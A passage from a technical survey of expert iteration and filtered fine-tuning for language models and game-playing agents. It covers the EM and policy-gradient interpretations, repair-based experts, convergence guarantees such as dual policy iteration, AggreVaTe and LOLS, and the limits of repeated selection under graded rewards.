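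- The *expectation step* holds the model fixed and chooses the best q. This is q(y) = π(y|x)/p, which makes the two sides equal. It is also the expert defined above.
- The *maximisation step* holds q fixed and trains the model to increase Σ q(y)·log π(y|x). This is training with the log loss on accepted outputs.

For example, suppose the model writes correct solution A with probability 0.2, correct solution B with 0.1, and a wrong solution with 0.7. Then p = 0.3 and log p = −1.20. The expectation step sets q to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, which keeps their 2:1 ratio. Suppose fine-tuning then changes the model's probabilities to 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45. The right-hand side is now −0.61, so log p must be at least that. p has risen to 0.55, so log p is −0.60.

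Training that raises the right-hand side can't lower the success probability, as long as q is exact. In practice q is never exact, because nobody can list every acceptable output. Sampling and filtering approximate it, because outputs that come from the model and pass the checker are random draws from q. Strictly, EM should accept reasoning with the probability that it leads to the right answer. But Yao and colleagues note that reasoning usually determines the answer, so this amounts to keeping the correct outputs.

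STaR departs from EM in two ways. First, it uses greedy decoding instead of random sampling, so a problem that the model would solve in 40% of random samples may contribute nothing because the single greedy attempt fails. Second, its hints change the distribution of reasoning, because what a model writes when it can see the answer may be quite unlike the reasoning that would have led it there.

The derivation may also help explain the surprising finding that a model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human ones. Singh and colleagues found this by training one model on a human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and another on a correct model-generated solution to each. They suspect the model's own solutions worked better because they are closer to what it would write anyway. The expert q is the closest to the current model in KL divergence of all the distributions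 over acceptable outputs, so imitating it requires the smallest change.

### The link to policy gradients

REINFORCE, the method that Anthony and colleagues compared with expert iteration in Hex, raises p directly. Let r be 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, the gradient of the success probability is

∇p = Σ r(y)·∇π(y|x) = E[r(y)·∇log π(y|x)],

where E is the average over outputs from the current model. With N fresh samples, the estimate is (1/N)·Σ rᵢ·∇log π(yᵢ|x). Rejected outputs contribute nothing, so what remains is the gradient of fine-tuning on the accepted outputs. Zelikman and colleagues made this observation about STaR. A single gradient step of filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples is therefore a REINFORCE step.

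On the first step after sampling, filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE make the same update because the EM bound and log p have the same slope at the current model. If training takes more steps on the same samples, the updates differ because the model has changed but the samples still come from the old one. REINFORCE would correct for this by weighting each output by π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x). Filtered fine-tuning normally omits this correction, so it continues the maximisation step of EM and fits the old expert more closely.

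Xiong and colleagues tested the correction in a variant called RAFT++, which also clips the weights so that an accepted output stops influencing training once its tokens have become sufficiently more likely. Average accuracy rose from 52.3% to 56.1% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 25.9% to 27.6% on a smaller one. Without clipping, the correction did worse than no correction.

Averaging within each problem also breaks the equality. Suppose K of the N samples pass, and the algorithm divides by K instead of N. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this approximately maximises log p instead of p. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so rarely solved problems count for more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact objective for N samples, the sum of pass@k/k for k from 1 to N. Its gradient weights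 each problem's ∇p by pass@N/p.

| Success probability p | Weight when dividing by N | Weight when dividing by K, with N = 8 | Weight under log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.7 | 100 |

With eight samples the weight cannot exceed 8, because a very hard problem usually produces no accepted output and therefore no gradient. ReST-EM's cap of ten has a milder effect. Problems with more than ten correct samples out of 32 all count equally, while harder ones still count in proportion to how often the model solves them.

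*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents the logarithm as the principled objective, since ordinary supervised learning also maximises a log-likelihood, and reports better results than standard methods in every setting tested. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it. They point out that a model able to solve every problem has the same optimum under both objectives, and that log p isn't a true likelihood when a problem has many correct outputs. These positions are compatible, because the choice of weights can't matter at a perfect score but does affect which problems a model learns first and, when it can't learn them all, which ones it fails to learn.

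Most policy gradient methods also learn from rejected outputs. They subtract a baseline b from the reward, often the average reward for the problem, so the update becomes (r − b)·∇log π. If one sample in four is correct and b = 0.25, the correct output gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own outputs, but it usually makes the estimate less noisy. With the baseline, each update also pushes the model directly away from its failures, which filtered fine-tuning never does.

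### Experts that repair and explain

Sampling and filtering work badly when p is close to zero. Several systems from 2026 get better results from the same model by giving it information about what went wrong or what the right action was.

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, applied this to Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. Their prover works on a problem until a proof passes or the budget runs out. After each failure, it receives only its last attempt and the compiler's messages. Successful repairs become training examples whose input is the failed proof and its messages. Problems that the prover solves on the first attempt become ordinary examples. In one test on a standard benchmark, three kinds of message accounted for just over half of all errors, so a repair learned on one problem has a good chance of helping with another.

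The prover could not repair proofs at first, so Li and colleagues began with pairs of failed and correct proofs and had a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the reasoning that leads from the failed proof to the correct one. They then switched to expert iteration because a prover makes different mistakes once it has learned to repair proofs. DAgger is based on the same argument, that a learner needs training on the states it reaches itself.

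In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both programs and their specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. An output has to compile, pass a set of tests and satisfy language models acting as judges. If it fails, the model gets the error messages and the judges' reasons and tries again, up to 8 times in the first two rounds of expert iteration and up to 16 in the last.

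Of 12,225 such chains, 4,960 ended in an accepted output. In the first round, 2,268 of 5,239 chains succeeded, and only 685 of those needed no repair. Without repair, the expert would have solved 13% of the tasks in that round instead of 43%. This comparison somewhat favors repair, since a chain uses several model calls and a single attempt uses one. But in a later test on 75 competition problems, repair still did better when each method had 16 calls, solving 82.7% of the problems compared with 61.3% for independent sampling.

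Wang and colleagues used accepted repairs to teach two skills. They kept some chains as examples of repair and rewrote others as single answers whose reasoning covers the first attempt, the feedback and the correction. Adding the first round's data raised pass@4 on specifications from 30.7% to 39.3%, although that data contained almost no new problems. Two more rounds and a batch of new problems raised it to 47.3%, but the score for writing programs fell from 52.0% to 48.7%. They then started reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

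*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite case, where the right action is known but the reasoning isn't. A poker solver, for example, computes how often to bet or fold in a given situation but doesn't explain why. LeAct reconstructs an explanation.

1. The model sees the situation and a rough description of the solver's choice, such as "mostly fold", and writes eight explanations.
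2. The algorithm measures how much each explanation raises the model's own probability of choosing the solver's action, compared with the model's usual reasoning.
3. It keeps the best two explanations, provided that they help at all.
4. The model trains to produce the explanation and then the solver's action, without having seen the description. It also trains to write better explanations for the next round.

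This resembles STaR's hints, but the filter is stricter. STaR checks only that the reasoning ends in the right answer, which is easy when the answer is in the prompt, while LeAct checks that the reasoning makes the right action more likely. The advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues chose explanations at random instead.

In a small poker game, LeAct did better than a standard form of expert iteration, in which the model reasons without help and trains on the attempts closest to the solver's choice. A perfect opponent could win 0.16 against the LeAct model and 0.44 against the expert iteration model. Access to the solver's exact actions doesn't explain the gap, because expert iteration did worse, at 1.03, when it trained on those actions too. However, LeAct uses twice as many training examples per round, because it also trains the model to write explanations, and all the tests used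 the same 8-billion-parameter model.

### Boundary cases

Several related methods lack at least one of the three parts of expert iteration, which are imitation, the improvement step and repetition.

DAgger with a fixed expert lacks only the improvement step of expert iteration. LeAct partly lacks it too. Its explanations come from the current model and improve with it, but its actions come from a fixed solver, so the model is never trained to play better than the solver.

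One-off distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It lacks expert iteration's improvement step and repetition, since nothing the small model learns changes the larger one. Distillation can still work better than expert iteration. Singh and colleagues found that a small PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from using ReST-EM to train on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training questions. Expert iteration is most useful when no stronger model is available to copy.

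A single round of filtered fine-tuning differs from expert iteration only in that it isn't repeated. To measure the effect of repetition, Singh and colleagues gave one round three times the usual number of samples. The resulting model scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. This small difference is only weak evidence for repeating the loop.

When a model trains on its own unfiltered output, the expert it imitates is identical to the apprentice. The average of ∇log π over the model's own outputs is zero, so only sampling noise changes the model. For instance, a set of 100 samples will miss an output of probability 0.01 about 37% of the time, and a model that fits those samples closely will then produce that output even less often. Even a crude filter makes the expert different from the apprentice. Singh and colleagues count a 2022 method as a single round of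 ReST-EM, although it had no answer key and kept the answers that won a majority vote among the model's own samples.

Online policy gradient methods use a checker and repeatedly sample and train, but they have no separate imitation stage. They take one or a few steps on each batch and then discard it, so the model never has a fixed expert to match. With 0/1 rewards, no baseline and one step per batch, this is the same as filtered fine-tuning with very short rounds, so the two differ only in round length. If rejected outputs carry negative weight, the update is no longer pure imitation.

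## When the loop is guaranteed to improve

A round of expert iteration can make the apprentice worse, even when the expert is better than the apprentice it was built from. If four premises all hold, no round makes the apprentice worse, and repeated rounds move it towards the best possible policy.

1. *The expert does better than the current apprentice.* Otherwise even perfect imitation gains nothing.
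2. *The new apprentice imitates the expert well in the states that the apprentice itself visits.* Otherwise a small mistake can take it to a state it has learned nothing about.
3. *Each update is small enough that those states do not shift much.* Otherwise the new apprentice acts in states that its training data did not include.
4. *The starting states cover those that a good policy would visit.* Otherwise the loop can settle on a poor policy because it never sees the states where better behaviour pays off.

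Premises 1 to 3 guarantee progress in a single round. A guarantee of ending up close to the best possible policy needs all four.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example of what happens without premise 2. The expert goes left and reaches the goal without penalty. Going right also carries no penalty if the next choice is correct, as the expert's would be. A learner trained only along the expert's path finds left and right equally good, so it may go right. Its data contain no example of the choice that follows, so it then has to guess and fails half the time, despite having no training error.

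### The performance difference lemma

Most of these guarantees rest on one identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let J(π) be the average total cost of policy π, so lower is better. For a second policy π′, let V′(s) and Q′(s,a) be its state and action values, measured as remaining cost. The difference A′(s,a) = Q′(s,a) − V′(s) is the *disadvantage* of the action, the extra cost of taking it instead of doing what π′ would do. The *performance difference lemma* is

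J(π) − J(π′) = Σ E[A′(s,a)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the task, and the states and actions come from running π. In words, the gap between two policies is the total disadvantage of one policy's actions, measured by the other policy's values, in the states where those actions actually happen.

For example, a kart has to get round two bends, and leaving the track has a cost of 1. The expert π′ steers correctly at each bend with probability 0.9, and the apprentice π with probability 0.8. Their expected costs are 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, a gap of 0.17. At the first bend, steering correctly has a disadvantage of 0.10 − 0.19 = −0.09, and steering wrongly has a disadvantage of 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. The apprentice's average disadvantage there is 0.8 × (−0.09) + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.09. The same calculation at the second bend gives 0.10, but the apprentice gets there only 80% of the time,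 so that bend adds 0.08. The total is 0.17, which matches the gap. Weighting the second bend by the expert's 90% chance of reaching it would have given 0.18.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proves the lemma by replacing π′ with π one step at a time, as in the proof of the DAgger bound, and adding up the changes in cost.

Many results use a discounted version, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. The lemma then becomes J(π) − J(π′) = E[A′(s,a)]/(1 − γ), where the average weights a state visited at step t in proportion to γ^t. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of the task, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

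The lemma compares a new apprentice with its expert on the states that the new apprentice visits. The training data contain only states that the old apprentice visited, so the size of the update matters.

### Conservative and dual policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's own answer was *conservative policy iteration*. It finds a policy π⁺ whose actions have the lowest cost under the current policy's values, then moves only a small part of the way towards it:

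π_{n+1} = (1 − β)·π_n + β·π⁺.

*Dual Policy Iteration* (Sun, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) adds an expert to this scheme and treats expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero as examples of the resulting method. In each round, planning or search builds an expert η_n that differs from the apprentice π_n by at most α. The new apprentice then learns to choose actions with low cost under the expert's values, while changing by at most β. Both limits apply to the total variation distance averaged over states. In each state, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. When α = 0, the expert is the same as the apprentice, and the method reduces to conservative policy iteration.

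Their theorem bounds the change in cost over one round:

J(π_{n+1}) − J(π_n) ≤ βε/(1 − γ)² − |A_n|/(1 − γ) − Δ_n(α).

A negative value on the left means the apprentice has improved. The terms on the right are as follows.

- Δ_n(α) is how much lower the expert's cost is than the current apprentice's.
- A_n is the average disadvantage of the new apprentice's actions under the expert's values, in the states the old apprentice visits. If it is negative, the new apprentice improves on the expert's individual decisions, and |A_n| is the size of that gain.
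- ε is the largest average disadvantage, positive or negative, that the new apprentice's actions have in any single state.
- βε/(1 − γ)² is the penalty for the shift in visited states. It grows with the size of the update and with the square of the task's effective length.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5, |A_n| = 0.02 and Δ_n = 0.8. The gains are 0.02/0.1 + 0.8 = 1.0. The published penalty is 50β, so β = 0.01 guarantees a fall in cost of at least 0.5, while β = 0.05 guarantees no fall. However, the penalty in the proof is 2βε/(1 − γ)², and the published theorem omits the 2. Restoring the 2 makes the penalty 100β, so guaranteeing the same fall requires β = 0.005.

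| β | Guaranteed fall, as published | Guaranteed fall, with the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.05 | None | None |

The theorem also assumes that the new apprentice has caught up with the expert, so that A_n is zero or negative. This is hard in a small step unless the expert is already close. By the lemma, an apprentice that doesn't change has A_n = (1 − γ)·Δ_n = 0.08. Replacing −|A_n|/(1 − γ) with A_n/(1 − γ) then gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which is correct for an unchanged policy. An apprentice that gets halfway, with A_n = 0.04, is guaranteed a fall of at least 0.4 minus the penalty. So the update has to be large enough to catch up with the expert but small enough to keep the visited states stable. Keeping the expert near the apprentice makes both easier, but usually leaves the apprentice less to learn.

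In the Hex and Go programs, the apprentice copied the search's choices instead of minimising cost under the search's values. For this kind of copying, Sun and colleagues replace the gain |A_n|/(1 − γ) with a loss, ε′·e/(1 − γ), where e is the chance of disagreeing with the expert and ε′ is the highest cost of a single wrong action. If e = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.5, the loss is 0.25. With Δ_n = 0.8 and β = 0.0025, the guaranteed fall is 0.8 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.3. Perfect copying would remove the loss but could only match the expert, while an apprentice that learns from the expert's values can outperform it.

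Premise 1 can also fail if the expert plans badly. Sun and colleagues consider an expert that plans with a learned model of the environment. If the model's predictions are off by δ on average in the apprentice's states, the expert's advantage shrinks by an amount proportional to γδ/(1 − γ) + γα/(1 − γ)². So the model only has to be accurate near the apprentice's usual behaviour, as long as the expert also stays close to it. On ten random decision problems with 1,000 states each, their method needed fewer episodes than conservative policy iteration, although each round took longer to compute.

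### Getting close to the best policy

A loop that improves in every round may still stop far from the best policy. Suppose progress has nearly stalled, so that Δ_n and |A_n| are both at most some small number ξ. Sun and colleagues show that the expert's cost then exceeds that of the optimal policy π* by at most

C·(ξ/(β(1 − γ)²) + ξ/(β(1 − γ))), where C = max d*(s)/ρ(s).

Here d*(s) is the share of time that the optimal policy spends in state s, and ρ(s) is the chance of starting there. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of runs begin, C is at least 200. If no run begins there, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

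The result needs other strong assumptions. The apprentice must be able to represent a policy that picks the best action under the expert's values in every state, as well as any mixture of the policies it can represent. Training must also find the best policy within the allowed step. Even then, ξ and C must be small for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.005 and C = 1, a stall at ξ = 0.00001 puts the expert within 0.22 of optimal. With C = 200, the bound is 44, which guarantees nothing if each step costs at most 1, because the total discounted cost can't exceed 10.

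Ross and Bagnell found a similar dependence in *no-regret policy iteration*. The method draws states from a chosen distribution ν, tries an action, and lets the current learner finish the task to measure the action's cost. The best learner it produces eventually has a cost at most T·Q·D higher than that of any policy π′ in its class, where T is the number of steps, Q is the largest possible remaining cost, and D measures how far ν is from the states that π′ visits. With T = Q = 100, a mismatch of D = 0.001 allows an extra cost of 10. If ν matched the states of an optimal policy, the method would find an optimal policy in the limit, but Ross and Bagnell knew of no way to guarantee such a match.

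Researchers can improve coverage by choosing where runs begin. Sun and colleagues suggest letting people reset the system to useful positions. Go-Exploit's archive of starting positions for board games may help for the same reason.

### AggreVaTe and LOLS

A learner can outperform a fixed expert, provided it learns how good or bad the results of actions are as well as which actions the expert takes. Ross and Bagnell's *AggreVaTe* (aggregate values to imitate) extends DAgger to do this.

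1. The current learner acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries some action there.
3. The expert takes over until the end, and the algorithm records the cost from the tried action onward.
4. The record joins the data from earlier rounds, and a new learner trains to choose actions with low recorded costs.

Costs matter because some mistakes are much worse than others. Ross and Bagnell describe a car on a cliff road. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A method that only counts disagreements with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff, whereas AggreVaTe records the high cost of doing so.

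AggreVaTe competes with the expert. As the rounds go on, the average cost of its learners is at most

J(expert) + T·ε_class,

so the best learner in the sequence does at least that well. In Ross and Bagnell's version, ε_class is the average gap between the best single policy in the class and the cheapest action in each state, over all the states in the pooled data. This can't be negative. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, compare the policy with the expert's own action instead, and their ε_class is negative when the class contains a policy that improves on the expert's decisions. In the kart example, a learner that always picks the cheaper action has a disadvantage of −0.09 at the first bend and −0.10 at the second. Its cost is 0.19 − 0.19 = 0, so it beats the expert that taught it. This is one step of policy improvement.

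AggreVaTe can still fail if the learner cannot do what the expert does. Ross and Bagnell imagine a driver choosing between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe road. The expert drives the short road well, so the costs recorded from the expert are lower there. The learner therefore chooses the short road, and falls off if none of its available policies can stay on it, even though it could have driven the long road.

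Chang and colleagues addressed this problem with *LOLS* (locally optimal learning to search). After each tried action, the fixed expert finishes the task with probability m, and otherwise the learner finishes it. The recorded costs therefore partly reflect what the learner can actually do. The guarantee covers a weighted sum:

m·(J(learner) − J(expert)) + (1 − m)·Σ (J(learner) − J_t) ≤ T·δ.

Here J(learner) is the average cost over the whole sequence of learners, and J_t is the lowest cost that a policy in the class could achieve by changing only the decision at step t. The term δ is the learning error, which may not vanish even with unlimited data.

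LOLS thus compares the learner with a mixture of the expert and the learner's own one-step changes. If δ is near zero, the learner either roughly matches the expert and has little to gain from changing any single decision, or beats the expert substantially. With m = 0.5, for example, a learner whose cost is 3 below the expert's may still be missing one-step improvements that add up to 3.

Chang and colleagues used a parsing task to test the choice of who finishes. In this task, the learner works out which word each word in a sentence depends on. The figures are the percentages of words the learner attached correctly after training on states it chose itself.

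| Quality of the fixed expert | Expert finishes | Mixture (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad (arbitrary legal actions) | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With an optimal expert, the mixture scored almost as well as letting the expert finish, and with a bad expert it scored 13.6 points higher. Premise 2 also mattered. When training used the bad expert's states instead of the learner's, the same mixture scored only 65.4.

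Reaching a policy that no single change improves may also take impractically long. Chang and colleagues constructed problems in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates proportional to 2^T, which is about a billion for T = 30. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapted LOLS to language models but dropped the random mixing because of its theoretical problems. The adapted method learns from the expert's values for a set number of iterations, then switches to reinforcement learning.

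### A sequence of policies that diverges

AggreVaTe's guarantee applies to the best learner in the sequence. Users often keep the last learner because it has trained on the most data, but Cheng and Boots showed that it can be the worst.

The example has two steps, and the policy plays the same number, x, at both. The first action moves the system from 0 to θx, and the cost is the squared distance between that position and the second action. The total cost is (θ − 1)²·x², so the best policy is x = 0. The expert always plays its current position, so its cost is zero from any position.

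AggreVaTe trains each new learner to match the expert in the positions that earlier learners reached. The best fit is the average of those positions, so the next x is θ times the average of all previous values of x. With θ = 10 and a start at x = 1, the sequence is 1, 10, 55, 220, and the cost rises from 81 to about 3.9 million. Each new x fits the old positions, but playing it moves the system to 10x. With θ = 0.5, the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125, and it approaches 0.

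In general, θ measures how strongly a change in the policy shifts the training problem, relative to how sharply the training loss rises away from its minimum. Cheng and Boots proved that the sequence converges if θ < 1, under smoothness and convexity assumptions, and that it can diverge if θ > 1. Convergence may still be slow. Their bound on the last learner's excess cost shrinks as N^(2(θ − 1)), where N is the number of rounds. Cutting the bound tenfold takes ten times as many rounds at θ = 0.5 and 100,000 times as many at θ = 0.9.

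Premise 3 fails here, and anchoring the learner to the expert can repair it. One way, which Ross and colleagues had proposed for DAgger, is to let the expert take some of the actions during data collection. For θ = 10 and two steps, the condition Cheng and Boots derived requires the expert to act about 95% of the time. They also proposed penalizing the learner for disagreeing with the expert in the expert's own states. The penalty's weight must exceed θ − 1, but the weight multiplies only the error due to the learner's limited class of policies, so a more flexible learner can keep the resulting error small.

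### Convergence in self-play

In a two-player game, a policy that beats its predecessor may lose to a different opponent. Theorists therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) studied a loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero and found three conditions under which it converges.

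- *Improvement:* from any state, search reduces the average error in the value and policy estimates by a chosen factor.
- *Generalisation:* there is a finite set of representative states such that, if the training labels there have error e, the trained model's error is at most c·e everywhere.
- *Exploration:* the loop reaches such a set in a limited number of steps on average, wherever it starts.

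The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round, as long as search removes more error than generalisation adds. Suppose c = 4 and the value error is 0.4. If search cuts the error to one eighth, the labels have error 0.05 and the trained model has error at most 0.2. Each such round at least halves the error, so after ten rounds it is at most about 0.0004. If search only cut the error to a third, the bound would rise from 0.4 to 0.53, and the theorem would no longer guarantee progress.

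Shah and colleagues proved that all three conditions hold for a version of the loop that combines random exploration, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, and nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a state's value from similar states in the data. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4), where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of dimensions of the state space. With d = 10, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. Shah and colleagues also showed that no method can do better than 1/ε^(d+2) on every such game, so even the best method would need about 4,000 times as many in the worst case. AlphaGo Zero's success must therefore depend on regularities in Go that its network can exploit and that are not part of this worst-case analysis.

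Other analyses relax different assumptions. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves convergence when the value estimates come from simulated runs of the current policy, as AlphaZero's do, provided the search looks far enough ahead. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyses repeated tree search using a different form of premise 4, a coefficient that measures how well the sampled states cover those that later policies may reach.

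### Convergence of filtered fine-tuning

With an exact checker, filtered fine-tuning satisfies premise 1 on every training problem that the model solves only sometimes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studies where repeated updates of this kind lead. It proves that, of all the policies that always succeed, policy gradient training with 0/1 rewards converges to the one closest in KL divergence to the starting model.

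In the proof, the two steps of expectation-maximisation are projections. The first projects onto the set of distributions that contain only accepted outputs, and the second onto the set of policies the model can represent. Repeating the two projections leads to a point where the sets meet.

In the earlier example, the model writes correct solution A with probability 0.2 and correct solution B with probability 0.1. A policy that only writes B has a KL divergence of 2.30 from this model, and one that only writes A has a divergence of 1.61. The expert in that example, which writes A two thirds of the time and B one third, has the minimum divergence, 1.20. All three policies have perfect accuracy, but fine-tuning on a teacher who always writes B would lead to the one furthest from the original model.

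This difference affects how much the model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on outside solutions reduced them, most sharply in mathematics. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-labelling experiment and 71% in the language models.

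To find the cause, they compared four methods on the science questions, varying whether training used fresh samples from the model and whether it used wrong answers. Training on fresh correct answers alone, which is filtered fine-tuning in very short rounds, preserved old abilities about as well as a standard method that also used wrong answers. The two methods that relied on outside data caused more forgetting. So the benefit comes from training on the current model's own outputs.

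Longer rounds keep much of this benefit. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that sampling data only from the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting. Regenerating the data at every pass through the training problems reduced forgetting substantially.

The convergence theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, a convex family of policies that includes at least one perfect policy, and further regularity conditions. It covers success as judged by the checker used in training and gives no guarantee for new problems.

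### Large neural networks

Large networks break most of these assumptions. Their training losses are not convex in their parameters, so training may not find the best policy within the allowed step. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a complete proof of how deep networks generalise seemed out of reach, so their generalisation condition remains an assumption for the models used in practice.

The step sizes in the theorems are also unrealistically small for long tasks. A game of 200 moves corresponds roughly to γ = 0.995. With ε = 0.5 and an expert advantage of 0.8, the penalty in dual policy iteration is 40,000β once the factor of 2 is restored. An apprentice that exactly catches up with its expert is then guaranteed to improve only if β is below 0.00002. The batch version of expert iteration in Hex set no such limit and trained each apprentice from scratch, yet it improved in every round.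 The premises are therefore sufficient for improvement but not necessary.

The qualitative advice has held up better than the numbers. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes stable self-play to small training steps, many games and a lot of tuning. Small steps reduce the risk of divergence but make learning slower, much as premise 3 would suggest.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* notes that search also depends on accurate value estimates. No theorem guarantees that a large network's estimates are accurate in every position, so a program can become very strong without approaching perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) discusses an argument by Zhou and Riis that this is especially likely in impartial games, such as Nim, where both players can make the same moves. The best move in these games depends on a pattern across the whole position,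 which is hard to infer from self-play alone.

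## How far the loop can go beyond its starting point

Shenfeld and colleagues showed that repeated filtered fine-tuning leads to the successful policy closest to the starting model. How much better that policy is depends on what the starting model could already write.

Suppose a model writes three correct solutions to a problem with probabilities 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02, and wrong solutions with a total probability of 0.50. The checker removes the wrong solutions, so the expert gives each correct one its old probability divided by 0.50.

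| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| After one round | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |

A model that fits this expert perfectly always succeeds, so in the second round the checker rejects nothing and the new expert is the same as the old one. The three solutions keep their ratio of 20:4:1, and a fourth correct solution that started with probability 0 would stay at 0.

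With a 0/1 checker and perfect fitting, the first round achieves all that filtering can on a problem. Real runs improve for longer, partly because each round fits its expert only approximately. Any other gain has to come from something besides the filter. Practice on one problem may help with another, and a deeper search, an error message or a hint may help the model find solutions that plain sampling misses. New problems also give the model new failures to learn from.

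Transfer between problems can matter a great deal. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.001, 32 samples contain a correct solution only 3% of the time. If training on other problems raises the probability to 0.05, the next 32 samples contain one 81% of the time, and filtering can then select it for training.

### Graded rewards

When the checker scores outputs instead of passing or failing them, selection can keep improving the model for many rounds. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Their motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The favourites end up in public datasets that later models train on.

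In the analysis, the current model p_t produces K outputs, and a person picks one of them with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is the reward of output x. The next model trains on the picks. As K grows, the new distribution approaches

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·e^{r(x)} / E_t[e^r],

where E_t is the average over outputs of the current model. Every round multiplies by the same factor and rescales, so after t rounds

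p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x)·e^{t·r(x)}.

The 0/1 filter follows the same rule, with 1 or 0 in place of e^{r(x)}. Multiplying by 1 or 0 a second time changes nothing, whereas multiplying by e^{r(x)} again favours the better outputs further. For example, three outputs might have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, with the best one rare at the start.

| Rounds | Best (reward 1) | Good (reward 0.8) | Poor (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
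| 0 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.000 |

The poor output disappears within ten rounds, but the best one takes about twenty to overtake the good one.

The same formula maximises a common objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection correspond to β = 1/t. Each extra round therefore acts like a weaker penalty for leaving the starting model, even though the training objective stays the same. A small K slows this down, since no output can become more than K times as likely in one round. With K = 4, an output that starts with probability 0.01 needs at least four rounds to reach 0.9, however high its reward.

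Their next result gives the size of the improvement:

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K)·Var_t[e^r]/e^{r*}.

Here Var_t is the variance over the current model's outputs, and r* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The expected exponentiated reward thus rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance. For unlimited K the gain is exactly Var_t[e^r]/E_t[e^r]. In the 0/1 example, with 1 and 0 in place of e^r, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the success rate rises from 0.5 to 1. The variance is then zero, so further selection brings no gain.

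If the starting model gives positive probability to outputs with the highest reward r*, p_t converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled to sum to 1. In the graded example, only the best output has nonzero probability in the limit. In the 0/1 example, the limiting probabilities are again 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04.

These theorems assume that the model can represent any distribution and fits each round's selected outputs exactly. Such a model never generalises from one output to another, so the theorems cover only the effect of selection.

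### Mixing in reference data

Many training sets also contain reference data from outside the latest round, such as photographs, human-written solutions or samples from the starting model. If a round uses λ parts of selected outputs for each part of reference data, selected outputs make up λ/(1 + λ) of the training set.

Ferbach and colleagues proved two results for a loop that starts at the reference distribution. First, the reward still improves. In every later round, the expected exponentiated reward exceeds its starting value by at least

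(λ/(1 + λ)³)·((K − 1)/K)·Var_ref[e^r]/e^{r*},

where Var_ref is the variance under the reference distribution. Second, if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model stays close to where it began, no matter how many rounds it trains for:

KL(p_t‖p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

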